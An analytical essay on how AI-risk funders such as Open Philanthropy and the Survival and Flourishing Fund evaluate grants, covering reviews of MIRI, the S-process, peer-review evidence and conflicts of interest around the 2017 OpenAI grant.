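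The restriction may also have kept a promising paper out of the review. MIRI had offered a game theory paper it had published at a leading AI conference, and Soares put the chance that an outside reviewer would rate it "good" at over 40%, higher than for any paper in the table. Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria. The paper built on a technique that Christiano had developed with two MIRI researchers, so Open Philanthropy may also have wanted to avoid a conflict of interest, though that is a guess.

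The advisers also had a second, less obvious stake. As MIRI (2016) mentioned when announcing the grant, all four had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which proposed studying safety through the machine learning systems people were already building. Open Philanthropy had said it wanted to fund work of that kind, so the advisers were comparing MIRI's programme with alternatives that included their own. No one has shown that they stood to gain financially. But people generally write a research agenda because they believe in it, so the advisers would probably have found MIRI's approach less promising however carefully they read the papers.

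Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's programme and its relevance to safe AI. The staff and advisers then met for a full day to compare impressions. They concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and, more tentatively, that its programme had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research the funder might support. According to one summary of the advisers' discussion, the papers amounted to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

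The advisers agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. That judgement has held up well, since the most capable AI systems are now built with deep learning. Reviewers who knew the method firsthand were better placed to foresee this than a panel of logicians would have been. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem more deeply than the others did, but his earlier work with MIRI could also explain his optimism. An outsider cannot tell how much each contributed.

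Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. It decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It said it could have justified any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and that it chose the amount it thought would best signal its attitude.

Many of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI a grant at all were independent of the technical reviews. MIRI had described the problem of aligning AI with human values long before most people took an interest in it, and its staff had put a lot of time into the review. Open Philanthropy also wanted a variety of approaches in the field, and it listed MIRI's closeness to its own values, particularly effective altruism, as a point in MIRI's favour. The reviews seem to have limited the size of the grant more than they determined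 whether MIRI got one. A group of strangers with equally weak reviews and no history with effective altruists would probably have had a harder time getting a grant.

Soares, of MIRI, called most of the criticism reasonable and said the reviews were roughly what he had predicted, but he disagreed about what they meant. He argued that *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* were easy results separately, and that the interesting discovery was that the two obvious methods behind them could not simply be combined. Working out how to combine them had led to logical induction. In his view, the reviewers had mostly judged how hard each theorem was to prove, when the difficult part had been deciding which theorems to look for.

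There had also been a misunderstanding about the sample. In comments under MIRI's fundraising appeal that autumn, Soares explained that Beckstead had asked for the most important results, so MIRI had not tried to pick the ones most likely to impress a stranger. When Soares warned that the papers would do badly, he meant that they were poor evidence of MIRI's output. Open Philanthropy took him to mean that the outside reviews would be poor evidence, and then gave weight to its advisers' opinions of the same papers. Partway through his 100 hours, Dewey wrote up what he had understood so far, and Soares found many points on which the two had misunderstood each other. Soares blamed himself for this.

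A sceptical commenter in the same discussion pointed out that MIRI could hardly have hoped for a more sympathetic hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with it before. If MIRI could not persuade them, he argued, weak research was a simpler explanation than a failure to communicate. This is a fair point, and the advance prediction doesn't fully answer it. Soares had correctly predicted how reviewers would react, but they would have reacted the same way to weak research. An organisation that expects bad reviews whether or not it is making progress needs to offer some other test, and in 2016 MIRI was mainly offering the hope that logical induction would turn out well.

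### One enthusiastic review

Open Philanthropy had planned to reassess MIRI in depth two years later. Instead, in October 2017, it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, which was not far below the amount it had declined to give.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) gives two main reasons for making a large grant to MIRI. The funder had by then made several other grants on AI risk, so a grant of that size no longer looked like such a strong endorsement. It had also received a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction from an unnamed machine learning researcher. This researcher was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning generally, and at least one of the funder's close advisers rated them as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications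 who was so excited about MIRI's work.

A funder can reasonably let one enthusiastic review outweigh several lukewarm ones. Suppose that valuable but unusual research gets an enthusiastic review 20% of the time and a lukewarm one 80% of the time, while research of little value gets an enthusiastic review 5% of the time and a lukewarm one 95% of the time. The funder then learns very little from a lukewarm review, because both kinds of research usually get one. An enthusiastic review quadruples the odds that the research is valuable.

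Enough lukewarm reviews can outweigh an enthusiastic one. With the same figures, nine lukewarm reviews and one enthusiastic one would reduce the odds to about 0.85 times their original value. A funder that keeps asking until somebody is enthusiastic, and then forgets the earlier answers, will end up too optimistic. MIRI's earlier outside reviewers had not seen logical induction, so their opinions had limited relevance to it. Open Philanthropy still took its advisers' doubts into account. It said that the balance of their opinions left it sceptical, and that the review had mainly strengthened the case that MIRI's work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. That chance may be enough for a funder willing to back long shots.

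One review is still a weak basis for a large increase, because reviewers disagree a great deal. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier et al., 2018), 43 scientists scored 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the US. Two scores for the same application were no more alike, on average, than two scores for different applications. The NIH had funded all 25, so none was really bad, and reviewers would presumably agree more about a wider range. But MIRI was also a borderline case on which reasonable experts differed. With another equally distinguished reviewer, the 2017 grant might have been much smaller.

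The reviewer also came recommended from within Open Philanthropy's own network. An interest in AI safety and the approval of a close adviser are useful qualifications, but they are more common among people already in that network. Of the reviewer's three qualifications, only their standing in machine learning was independent of it.

A sceptical commenter bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable to MIRI's research. The commenter conceded, and Shulman had the money sent to MIRI.

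By 2019 a committee had taken over the decision from a single investigator and the technical advisers. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) names the Committee for Effective Altruism Support as the grant investigator, and the committee's combined judgements set the amount at $2,652,500 over two years. Open Philanthropy said that it saw the basic arguments for and against much as before. It gave a further $7.7 million in 2020, which brought its general support for MIRI since 2016 to about $14.6 million. Pooling judgements makes a grant less dependent on any one reviewer's enthusiasm, but it does less to correct a bias that the whole committee shares. A committee set up to support effective altruism was likely to view favourably an organisation that Open Philanthropy regarded as part of the effective altruism community.

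### How the S-process combines judgements

A committee that pools its opinions needs some rule for doing it. Votes and average scores are the usual ones, and both tend to favour projects that nobody minds. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a different rule, which Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed together, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. They call it the S-process, with the S standing for "simulation", and they call the advisers "recommenders". It works roughly like this:

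1. Each recommender estimates how valuable the first dollar to an applicant would be, how quickly the value of further dollars falls, and the point at which another dollar would be worth nothing.
2. The recommenders read each other's estimates, discuss the applications on which they disagree, and revise their figures.
3. Tallinn makes the same kind of estimate about the recommenders themselves. He sets a value on letting each one direct a first dollar, a second, and so on.
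4. Software spends the money in small steps of around $1,000. At each step the money goes to the recommender whom Tallinn currently values most, and on to the applicant whom that recommender currently values most, taking into account what the applicant has already received from everyone.
5. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

Suppose three recommenders, Ann, Bob and Cat, are considering two projects. Ann thinks the first dollar to an unusual project is worth 9 points, while Bob and Cat think it is worth nothing. All three think the first dollar to a conventional project is worth 8. These values fall linearly as a project receives more money, reaching zero at $200,000. Tallinn trusts the three equally and has $120,000 to give, so each directs $40,000.

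Ann gives her $40,000 to the unusual project. Its value to her falls from 9 to 7.2 as she funds it, but the conventional project's value falls faster because Bob and Cat are both funding it. The unusual project ends up with $40,000 and the conventional one with $80,000.

If the software had averaged the three opinions first, the unusual project would have received nothing. Its average value starts at 3 points, while the conventional project's average is still 3.2 points after it has received the entire $120,000.

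The S-process therefore protects projects that one knowledgeable person believes in and the others don't understand. MIRI's supporters would say its research needed this protection in 2016. The process also exposes the fund to the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic recommender decides. If Bob valued the unusual project at zero because he thought it would do harm, it would still get its $40,000 unless he could change Ann's mind.

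Conflict-of-interest rules for an S-process also need to guard more against favours than against grudges. Bob cannot ruin a rival by scoring it low, because Ann and Cat can still fund it. But if Ann is a friend of the applicant, she can get it a $40,000 grant on her own.

The rules in a 2021 round, which distributed $9.6 million, focused on preventing favours. Recommenders declared their conflicts at the first meeting, and the group voted on them. Someone with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not otherwise join the discussion or direct money to the applicant. In the example, this rule would leave the unusual project with nothing, since Ann was its only supporter. An applicant with several supporters would lose much less. The rule is hardest on odd projects that only the applicant's friends understand, and some of those will be good.

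In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund made some grants that reflected consensus and others that reflected the support of particular recommenders. It added a "Synthetic Mean Recommender" to the human recommenders, a simulated member whose values were the average of everyone else's. This simulated member accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, a safety research institute that many recommenders evidently liked but did not put first. It recommended nothing for MIRI, whose grant came almost entirely from the Freedom Track, a group focused on keeping AI from concentrating power. The simulated member directed about a tenth of the money in the round, so backing from individual recommenders still counted for much more than consensus.

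A few recommenders can direct a lot of money this way. The fund had expected the three people in the Freedom Track to recommend between $2 million and $4 million, but they recommended $14 million, nearly as much as the six in the Main Track. Most of MIRI's share, however, was a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors also give, and those donors may know MIRI through different people.

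The Main Track, whose members included Soares and Malo Bourgon of MIRI, recommended little for MIRI itself. But it put $251,000 towards a separate applicant, the Eisenstat Research Program, whose $593,000 was to be split equally between MIRI and another charity. A charity in this position may only be passing money on to a project that has no legal status of its own. It still has an interest in the grant, and a conflict rule that applies only to the named applicant would not cover that interest.

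The Survival and Flourishing Fund is more open than most about how it finds its advisers. For the 2026 round, it drew up a list of candidates with its funder and invited people from it. It also asked the public to suggest names or networks to search, which can bring in people whom Tallinn and his staff would never have met. In earlier rounds, Tallinn also used some randomness in the final choice of advisers, which makes it harder for applicants to befriend the right people in advance. Recommenders must skim every application that has won an advance grant, including those from strangers, but they need not evaluate each one fully. They will find it easier to give a confident estimate for an applicant they already know.

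Habryka has come to think that the fund restricts its recommenders too much. In *podcast austin and oli on funding and incubating projects*, he told Austin Chen that its small board was averse to risk and had strong opinions about which grants to allow. He gave the example of a rule permanently barring applicants for anything resembling advocacy of violence, even a joke in which a fictional character advocates it. Habryka has an interest here, as he runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which was in line for $1.3 million from the 2025 round. Still, his complaint illustrates how the people who administer such a process can limit what its advisers recommend before the advisers see any applications.

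### Evidence from medical research

None of these cases shows whether experts' knowledge helps more than their bias hurts, because nobody can tell how good the rejected projects would have been. The economist Danielle Li found a way around that problem in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), which covers about 100,000 NIH applications scored by committees of working scientists.

Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. Applicants with many close reviewers may be better scientists, so simply comparing them with other applicants would be misleading. The committees have both permanent and temporary members, who have similar qualifications, but the permanent members have more influence. Li therefore compared applicants who had the same number of close reviewers but different numbers of permanent members among them. Any difference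 in how these applicants were treated was likely to come from the reviewers' influence. Li measured the quality of a proposal by the publications and citations that the research later produced. This was possible even for rejected applicants, because they often carry on with part of the work.

Closeness biased the NIH committees' decisions. For applications of equal quality, each additional close reviewer with a permanent seat raised the chance of funding by roughly 2%. But the committees were also better at telling good applications from bad ones when they had influential members who knew the area. The benefit of this knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from bias, so a rule replacing close reviewers with impartial ones could have made the NIH's choices worse.

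This supports using advisers who know the field, but it is much weaker evidence for using friends. Citing someone's work is a weak tie, and the NIH excludes an applicant's close collaborators and colleagues from the decision. Christiano's connection to MIRI was closer than most of those Li studied. An NIH committee also has a couple of dozen members, enough to dilute one person's partiality, while Open Philanthropy had four advisers and the Freedom Track had three recommenders.

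An adviser's closeness to an applicant's work can also hurt the applicant. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned medical research proposals to evaluators at a leading university. The evaluators gave lower scores to proposals nearer their own field, and also to highly novel ones. One explanation is that experts see more of the flaws in work they know well. Both effects could have counted against MIRI's papers in 2016, which were highly novel and were read by advisers working on the same broad problem. A funder that worries only about favouritism would not correct for these effects.

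Li could measure this because the NIH had kept its scores and because citations are a tolerable measure of success in medicine. AI risk research has no measure that most of the field would accept, and counting citations would have penalised MIRI for working outside established subjects. A rough version of Li's study is still possible. The S-process already collects estimates of applicants' value from several recommenders, along with the recommenders' declared conflicts. After five years, judges who did not know who had recommended what could assess the applicants' work. The fund could then check whether recommenders had judged people they knew more accurately or only more generously.

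## Conflicts of interest and the 2017 grant to OpenAI

A funder has to decide in advance which personal ties should keep someone out of a decision. Open Philanthropy faced an unusually hard case in March 2017, when it announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, shared a house with two OpenAI researchers and was engaged to the sister of one of them.

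### What counts as a conflict

*The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2009) gives a careful definition of conflict of interest, from a field that was debating the subject long before AI risk funders existed. The primary interest is the purpose of a professional's work. For a doctor this is the welfare of patients, and for a grant investigator it is presumably choosing the grants that do the most good. A secondary interest is something else the person might want from the decision, such as money, promotion or a favour for a friend. A conflict of interest exists when the circumstances create a substantial risk that a secondary interest will have too much influence on a judgement about the primary one. Experience of similar cases has to support the belief in that risk.

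Most secondary interests are respectable, and having one does not make a person biased. Bias is a lean in the judgement itself. An investigator with no ties to an applicant can still be biased against the applicant's style of mathematics. An investigator who is married to the applicant has a conflict even if they judge the proposal fairly and would have made the same grant to a stranger. Thompson ignores motives because outsiders can't see them, the people deciding may not know their own, and a proper inquiry would be intrusive.

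Corruption is worse than either. *Conflict of interest in government* (Fung and Thompson, 2024) applies Thompson's earlier scheme to public officials. In its account, an official acts corruptly when secondary interests prevail over the primary one.

*Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) argues that agreement is not a conflict, because beliefs, training and theoretical commitments are part of being a researcher. Nobody can get rid of them, and they do not push people in a predictable direction. Personal relationships can create conflicts, because people usually help their friends and harm their enemies. By this test, an investigator who fears advanced AI has no conflict when assessing an institute that shares that fear. When Paul Christiano reviewed MIRI's research in 2016, his past collaboration with MIRI was a conflict, but his belief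 in a different research agenda was not. Thompson might have counted the agenda as well, since the secondary interests he lists include recognition and professional advancement.

A wide definition of conflict of interest can exclude the wrong people. Bero and Grundy cite an analysis of advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration. It found that each time an expert withdrew over an "intellectual" conflict, the committee's decision favoured industry, and that no expert had ever had to withdraw for supporting a drug. In another of Fung and Thompson's examples, given by Harvard's Ash Center, the government barred an economist from working on student loan policy because she had a student loan. A funder that excluded everyone who already worried about AI would leave its decisions to people who weren't worried, and who also have beliefs about AI.

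Someone can also owe duties to two organisations. The US National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* calls this a conflict of obligation, since either duty could fairly come first. A funder's executive who joins a grantee's board is in this position. As a director, the executive owes loyalty to the grantee, while the funder may want to criticise the grantee or stop funding it.

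Most policies also refer to actual, potential and perceived conflicts. If an investigator's brother runs a laboratory, the conflict is potential until the laboratory applies for money, and actual once its application reaches the investigator. A perceived conflict is one that outsiders suspect, perhaps because an investigator and an applicant have the same surname. Thompson dislikes the contrast between actual and perceived conflicts because it suggests that a conflict is real only if it has swayed somebody. He would limit the charge of a conflict to circumstances that clear rules describe and that reasonable people who know the public facts would recognise. The shared surname would fail that test once people knew that the two were not related.

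Conflicts also differ in how long they last. A grantee that pays for an investigator's trip to a conference creates a one-off conflict, which the investigator can end by returning the money. An investigator whose spouse is an executive at the grantee has a continuing conflict, which comes up at every renewal. Thompson considers a conflict more severe when the relationship is long and close, the secondary interest is valuable and the person has wide discretion. It is also more severe when a bad decision would do wide damage and nobody independent reviews it.

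### How the policy works

Open Philanthropy published a summary of its conflict policy before it changed its name. A grant investigator's ties went through five steps:

1. The investigator listed relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, professional mentors and mentees, anyone who supported them financially, and any other interest that might overlap with their grants.
2. They updated the list at least once a year, and ideally whenever something changed.
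3. The legal team went through the list with the organisation's leaders, and sometimes with the investigator, and drew up a shorter list of "material conflicts" that needed action.
4. The team chose a remedy for each. The mildest was to tell the people who would approve the grant. A stronger one was to have an independent reviewer evaluate it, and the strongest was recusal.
5. At the start of every investigation or renewal, the investigator made sure that their manager and the other approvers knew about the conflict and the remedy.

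The remedy depended partly on how intense the conflict was, how unfair the decision might be or look, and whether a reasonable alternative reviewer was available. The last factor made the rules looser in effect for subjects with few experts. That makes sense if the aim is to judge the work accurately, but favours are also hardest for anyone else to spot in those subjects.

The procedure relies on investigators to report their own conflicts. The incentives favor disclosure, since nobody gets into trouble for disclosing too much and failing to disclose can count as poor performance. But a friendship that becomes close in March might not reach the list until the following January. Only grant investigators have to keep a list, while other staff report conflicts as they arise. The summary has no rule for outside technical advisers, who may have the closest ties to an applicant.

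Coefficient Giving has kept most of this under its new name. Its current policy no longer mentions a "material conflicts" list or sorts conflicts into one-off and continuing ones, and the legal team recommends measures after reading the disclosures. Coefficient Giving also now generally discourages staff from joining the boards of nonprofits, especially grantees, because a director's duties of loyalty and confidentiality can conflict with their job. It suggests that they attend board meetings as observers or send detailed feedback instead. It still allows board service under certain conditions, but Karnofsky's seat at OpenAI would now be an exception to its general advice.

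### Other funders and the law

In 2020, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's part-time managers posted *Request for Feedback*, a draft policy that treated only close family ties and current or recent romantic relationships as sufficient cause for recusal. Under the draft, a manager who lived with an applicant could still vote if the fund disclosed this publicly when it made the grant. Managers also had to disclose close friendships with applicants, for which the draft suggested a threshold of about four hours of intensive time together a month.

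Several commenters thought this was far too lax. The manager replied that usually only one or two people at the fund understood a given project, and that the whole team could spend at most an hour on each grant. If the person who understood the project withdrew, the others would either reject the application or take their colleague's word for it, so their votes would only look independent. A critic answered that a recused manager could still supply information, and that the others would then have to investigate more thoroughly. The manager's argument is strong if the fund has only an hour to spend on each grant, but it also gives the fund a reason to spend longer.

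A later internal version of the policy made recusal the default for close friends, close colleagues and housemates, though the recused manager could still answer questions. If nobody else could judge the application, the fund would try to pass it to another funder. If that failed, the fund preferred an evaluation by someone with a conflict to no evaluation. The fund has since closed, so neither version still applies.

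UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, is much stricter. UKRI's *Declaration of interests* says that knowing an applicant through working in the same field does not by itself disqualify a reviewer. But a personal, financial or professional relationship with anyone named on the application counts as a conflict. Reviewers also have a conflict if they were an applicant's doctoral supervisor, manager or group leader in the past three years, if an applicant was theirs, or if the applicant's organisation pays them more than £5,000 a year. UKRI does not invite people with known conflicts to assess the application. Panel members with a conflict can't see the other reviewers' comments and may have to leave the room. If a conflict emerges after a review is submitted, UKRI discards it.

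UKRI can follow these rules because most of its applications are in subjects with plenty of other reviewers. A funder with only two possible reviewers for a proposal would have to turn away some good applicants to follow the same rules.

US tax law sets a minimum standard on conflicts of interest for private foundations, typically charities funded by a single family or company, by penalising "self-dealing" between a foundation and certain insiders. According to the IRS's *Taxes on self-dealing*, an insider who makes a forbidden deal owes 10% of the amount for each year until it is corrected, and a further 200% if they fail to correct it. The IRS's *IRC Section 4946* lists the insiders, who include large donors, the foundation's managers, and both groups' spouses, ancestors and descendants. Siblings, friends, housemates and fiancés are not on the list, and an investigator at a separate organisation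 that only recommends grants may not be either.

The IRS's *Private foundations* explains that a foundation's grant to a public charity is not self-dealing merely because one of the charity's directors also manages the foundation. In one ruling, the IRS accepted a grant to a hospital that shared two trustees with the foundation. The self-dealing rules are meant to stop people from using a foundation's money for themselves, and they hardly restrict an investigator who funds an old friend's institute.

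| Tie to the applicant | Coefficient Giving | Long-Term Future Fund (2020 draft) | UKRI | US self-dealing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | Legal team chooses a remedy | Recusal | Conflict | Covered for managers and large donors, with exceptions |
| Former mentor | Legal team chooses a remedy | Not mentioned | Conflict for three years | Not covered |
| Close friend | Legal team chooses a remedy | Disclosure | Conflict | Not covered |
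| Housemate | Only as an "other" interest | Public disclosure | Conflict | Not covered |

### What each remedy costs

Suppose an investigator receives an application from an institute led by her former mentor. Only two other people can judge the work, and both know it less well than she does. All three score projects out of ten. Her scores are typically off by one point in either direction, theirs are typically off by two, and everyone's errors are independent. She also unknowingly raises the institute's score because she likes and admires her mentor.

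If the funder only tells the approvers about the tie, and they leave her score unchanged, it keeps the best-informed judgement but also all of the favour. Averaging her score with one reviewer's halves the favour. If she withdraws and the two others decide, the favour is removed, but the funder loses the person who knows most. The total error in the table is the square root of the sum of the squared random error and the squared remaining favour.

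| Remedy | Typical random error | Share of the favour left | Total error if she adds half a point | Total error if she adds two points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the approvers | 1.0 | All | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Average her score with one reviewer's | 1.1 | Half | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Recusal, with the two others deciding | 1.4 | None | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Average all three scores | 1.0 | A third | 1.0 | 1.2 |

For a small favour, recusal is the least accurate remedy, because the funder loses its best judge to remove a favour of half a point. Telling the approvers is clearly the least accurate remedy when the favour is large. Recusal becomes more accurate than a single independent reviewer once the favour exceeds about 1.7 points.

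Using all three people is the most accurate option in both cases, and would remain so until the favour reached three points. But it takes up the time of the only two other experts on the subject. It also may not satisfy a rival applicant with no former student at the funder, because a third of the favour would still count against that applicant, and only recusal would remove all of it.

The approvers could mark the score down once they know about the tie, but they would have to guess by how much. If the investigator had already been hard on her mentor to avoid suspicion, the institute would be marked down twice. Thompson also warns that disclosure sometimes makes people more trusting when it should make them more wary. Recusal can also introduce bias if one of the two remaining judges competes with the mentor, because the funder may then have replaced a judge biased towards the mentor with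 one biased against.

### Thirty million dollars for a partnership

OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2017 it worked mostly on making AI more capable. It asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a much larger proposal. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it chose. Under the proposal, Karnofsky would join the board and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director.

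Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership with OpenAI. It wanted to be close to one of the few industry organisations that employed top researchers and were trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to get to know leading researchers and to make safety a more respectable career.

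At the end of the page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

Open Philanthropy also described OpenAI's leaders as sharing its values, which is not a conflict of interest on Bero and Grundy's view. The engagement and the shared house clearly were a conflict, and Thompson's criteria make it a severe one, because the relationships were close and continuing, the grant was unusually large and novel, and Karnofsky ran the organisation that recommended it. The board seat added a conflict of obligation.

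The two advisers' position has attracted less attention than the engagement, but may have mattered more. Open Philanthropy had concluded, largely from its technical advisers' views, that OpenAI and DeepMind were the best candidates for a partnership. It did not say which advisers, but at least two of its technical advisers worked for one of the two candidates.

UKRI's rules would have kept Karnofsky and both advisers out of the assessment of the grant. Under the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 draft rules, living together would have required public disclosure but not recusal, and Open Philanthropy did make that disclosure. The self-dealing rules would probably not have applied, since OpenAI was a charity and a fiancée's brother does not legally count as family.

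### Whether the process was sound

Karnofsky's defenders can say that he hid nothing. Open Philanthropy published the ties, although it stopped publishing most such disclosures five months later. Its staff visited OpenAI and talked to other AI laboratories and to safety organisations before deciding. The housemates probably knew more about OpenAI than anyone else the funder could have asked. The grant was also hard to make at arm's length because its whole purpose was to get close to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy listed the existing informal relationships as an advantage because it expected them to make communication easier.

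That defence would excuse almost any grant to a friend, since friends are always easier to talk to. Open Philanthropy could have kept Karnofsky and the advisers as sources of information and given the evaluation to someone who neither lived with them nor worked for OpenAI. It would have lost very little knowledge by doing so. The grant page describes outside conversations but no independent evaluation. Another member of staff could also have taken the board seat. Open Philanthropy therefore appears to have disclosed the conflict well but managed it rather poorly.

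Open Philanthropy sensibly planned to ask in later reviews whether the partnership had changed anything concrete at OpenAI or in the funder's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still one of the leading groups, and whether the two organisations still agreed on the main risks. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one. But Open Philanthropy did not say what would count as failure, and Karnofsky, who was best placed to answer the questions, also had the most reason to hope for favourable answers.

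Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally each year and in more depth after three years. In *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?*, Magnuson (July 2022) reported finding neither a published review nor a further grant, and guessed that the funder had been disappointed. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, offered a more mundane explanation: OpenAI had created a for-profit company in 2019 and could raise money elsewhere. Open Philanthropy may also have carried out a review without publishing it. It had at first assumed that it would publish in-depth reviews of its grants, but Davis (2018) explained in *An Update to How We’re Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* that it was already reconsidering this. Open Philanthropy had justified the OpenAI grant by what it expected to learn and change, but it never gave outsiders an account of either.

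### From OpenAI's board to Anthropic

Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei married in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Holden Karnofsky*. She and her brother both worked at OpenAI and became vice presidents there. Their promotions are not evidence of a favour, since both were capable and the organisation was growing. But Karnofsky, as a director, was now supervising an organisation whose executives included his wife and brother-in-law.

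Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that both Amodeis left OpenAI in 2020 and then founded Anthropic with several colleagues. In *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, Willison quotes a news report in which three unnamed people say that a senior scientist who left to form Anthropic had first gone to the board with other researchers and tried to get Sam Altman, the chief executive, removed. The description fits Dario Amodei. If it was him, the board that turned the researchers down included his brother-in-law, Karnofsky. That would be a very strong case for recusal, though outsiders don't know whether Karnofsky took part in the decision.

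Karnofsky left the board in the autumn of 2021. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* records that he cited a potential conflict because his wife was helping to start Anthropic. By Thompson's definition, the conflict was already actual, since a director of one AI company was married to a founder of its competitor. Karnofsky had stayed on the board for more than a year after the three-year grant was due to end.

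Karnofsky remained a chief executive of Open Philanthropy until 2023, so for about two years the head of the largest funder of AI risk research was married to the president of a frontier AI company. He wrote that he often began meetings by mentioning the marriage, and that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. She had made a legally non-binding pledge to donate 80% of her Anthropic shares, but had not pledged any of her OpenAI shares.

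When Karnofsky was considering work on safety standards for AI companies, he said he might only give advice, without formal power, or might decide he couldn't work on standards at all. He also argued that many contributors to such standards would be company employees, who have a more direct conflict than his, and that excluding them all wouldn't be sensible. That is a good argument for listening to people with conflicts, but a weaker one for letting them decide. The pledge reduces the conflict somewhat, but the remaining fifth of a founder's stake in a company like Anthropic is still a great deal of money. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025.

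### The 2023 board crisis

Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in September 2021, around the time Karnofsky left. Some outsiders have guessed that he suggested her. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman. He returned within days, and she resigned. Toner (2023) wrote that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, not about slowing its work. Six months later she publicly accused Altman of repeated dishonesty (Hetzner, 2024).

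Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He also testified that Anthropic had at first been excited about a merger after Altman's dismissal. Drew notes that a merger could have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI. The talks soon failed over practical obstacles. Sutskever remembered Toner supporting the idea, but the Marketing AI Institute reports that she disputed his account.

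There is little evidence that the shared house in 2017 led to the merger talks in 2023. Karnofsky had been off the board for two years, and Sutskever was an OpenAI founder with complaints of his own. Still, the ties made the directors' motives easier to question. After dismissing the chief executive, the board discussed handing the company to a competitor, and at least one director had worked for a funder whose former head is married to the competitor's president.

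### Whether the grant did good or harm

A badly run process can still produce a good grant, so the grant's effects need separate treatment. Hoffman (2017) criticised the grant within weeks of its announcement, in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. Hoffman noted that some people thought the seat was cheap, because $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that donors had pledged to OpenAI. Hoffman replied that if the money mattered little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted something else, probably the approval of a funder associated with safety. If the money mattered a lot, Open Philanthropy was enlarging an organisation that Hoffman thought was increasing the danger.

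Commenters objected that OpenAI had famous founders and plenty of talent, so it hardly needed anyone's endorsement. One of them also noted that pledged money is not the same as money received. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its costs, so its total spending was around $32 million. A grant of $10 million a year was nearly a third of that, which makes the possibility that Open Philanthropy helped OpenAI grow more serious than the possibility that its endorsement mattered.

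Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, has defended the decision. After reviewing messages from the time and talking to Karnofsky, he saw almost no chance that OpenAI would have failed to get started without the grant. He thought it would most likely have run short of money sooner and set up its for-profit company before 2019, or that its other early donors would have given more. If so, the grant may have kept OpenAI a pure nonprofit for a little longer.

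OpenAI already existed in 2017, so the main worry was that the grant would speed up its progress, not that it would keep the organisation alive. Frontier research depends partly on luck, and more money pays for more attempts. An extra success in 2018 could have brought in investors earlier or on better terms. Moskovitz's answer, that others would have provided the money, is plausible because OpenAI had rich backers. But if he is right, the grant also did less for OpenAI's safety work, except through Karnofsky's presence on the board.

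Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns at OpenAI and encouraged its leaders to spend time on them, but that it is hard to prove what one director changed. Karnofsky has conceded that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal. He thought that OpenAI had also done good and set useful precedents, and that the grant had mainly bought a role in its early decisions.

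Critics reply that the influence did not last. By the end of 2023, Altman had returned as chief executive and Toner had left the board. They also suspect that the funder's approval drew people who cared about safety into jobs that made AI more capable, and their work may have been worth far more to OpenAI than $30 million. Defenders answer that Open Philanthropy was buying a chance of influence, and that for a few days in November 2023 it looked quite possible that Altman would not return. But even if the dismissal had succeeded, it would be hard to credit the 2017 grant with a later board's decision.

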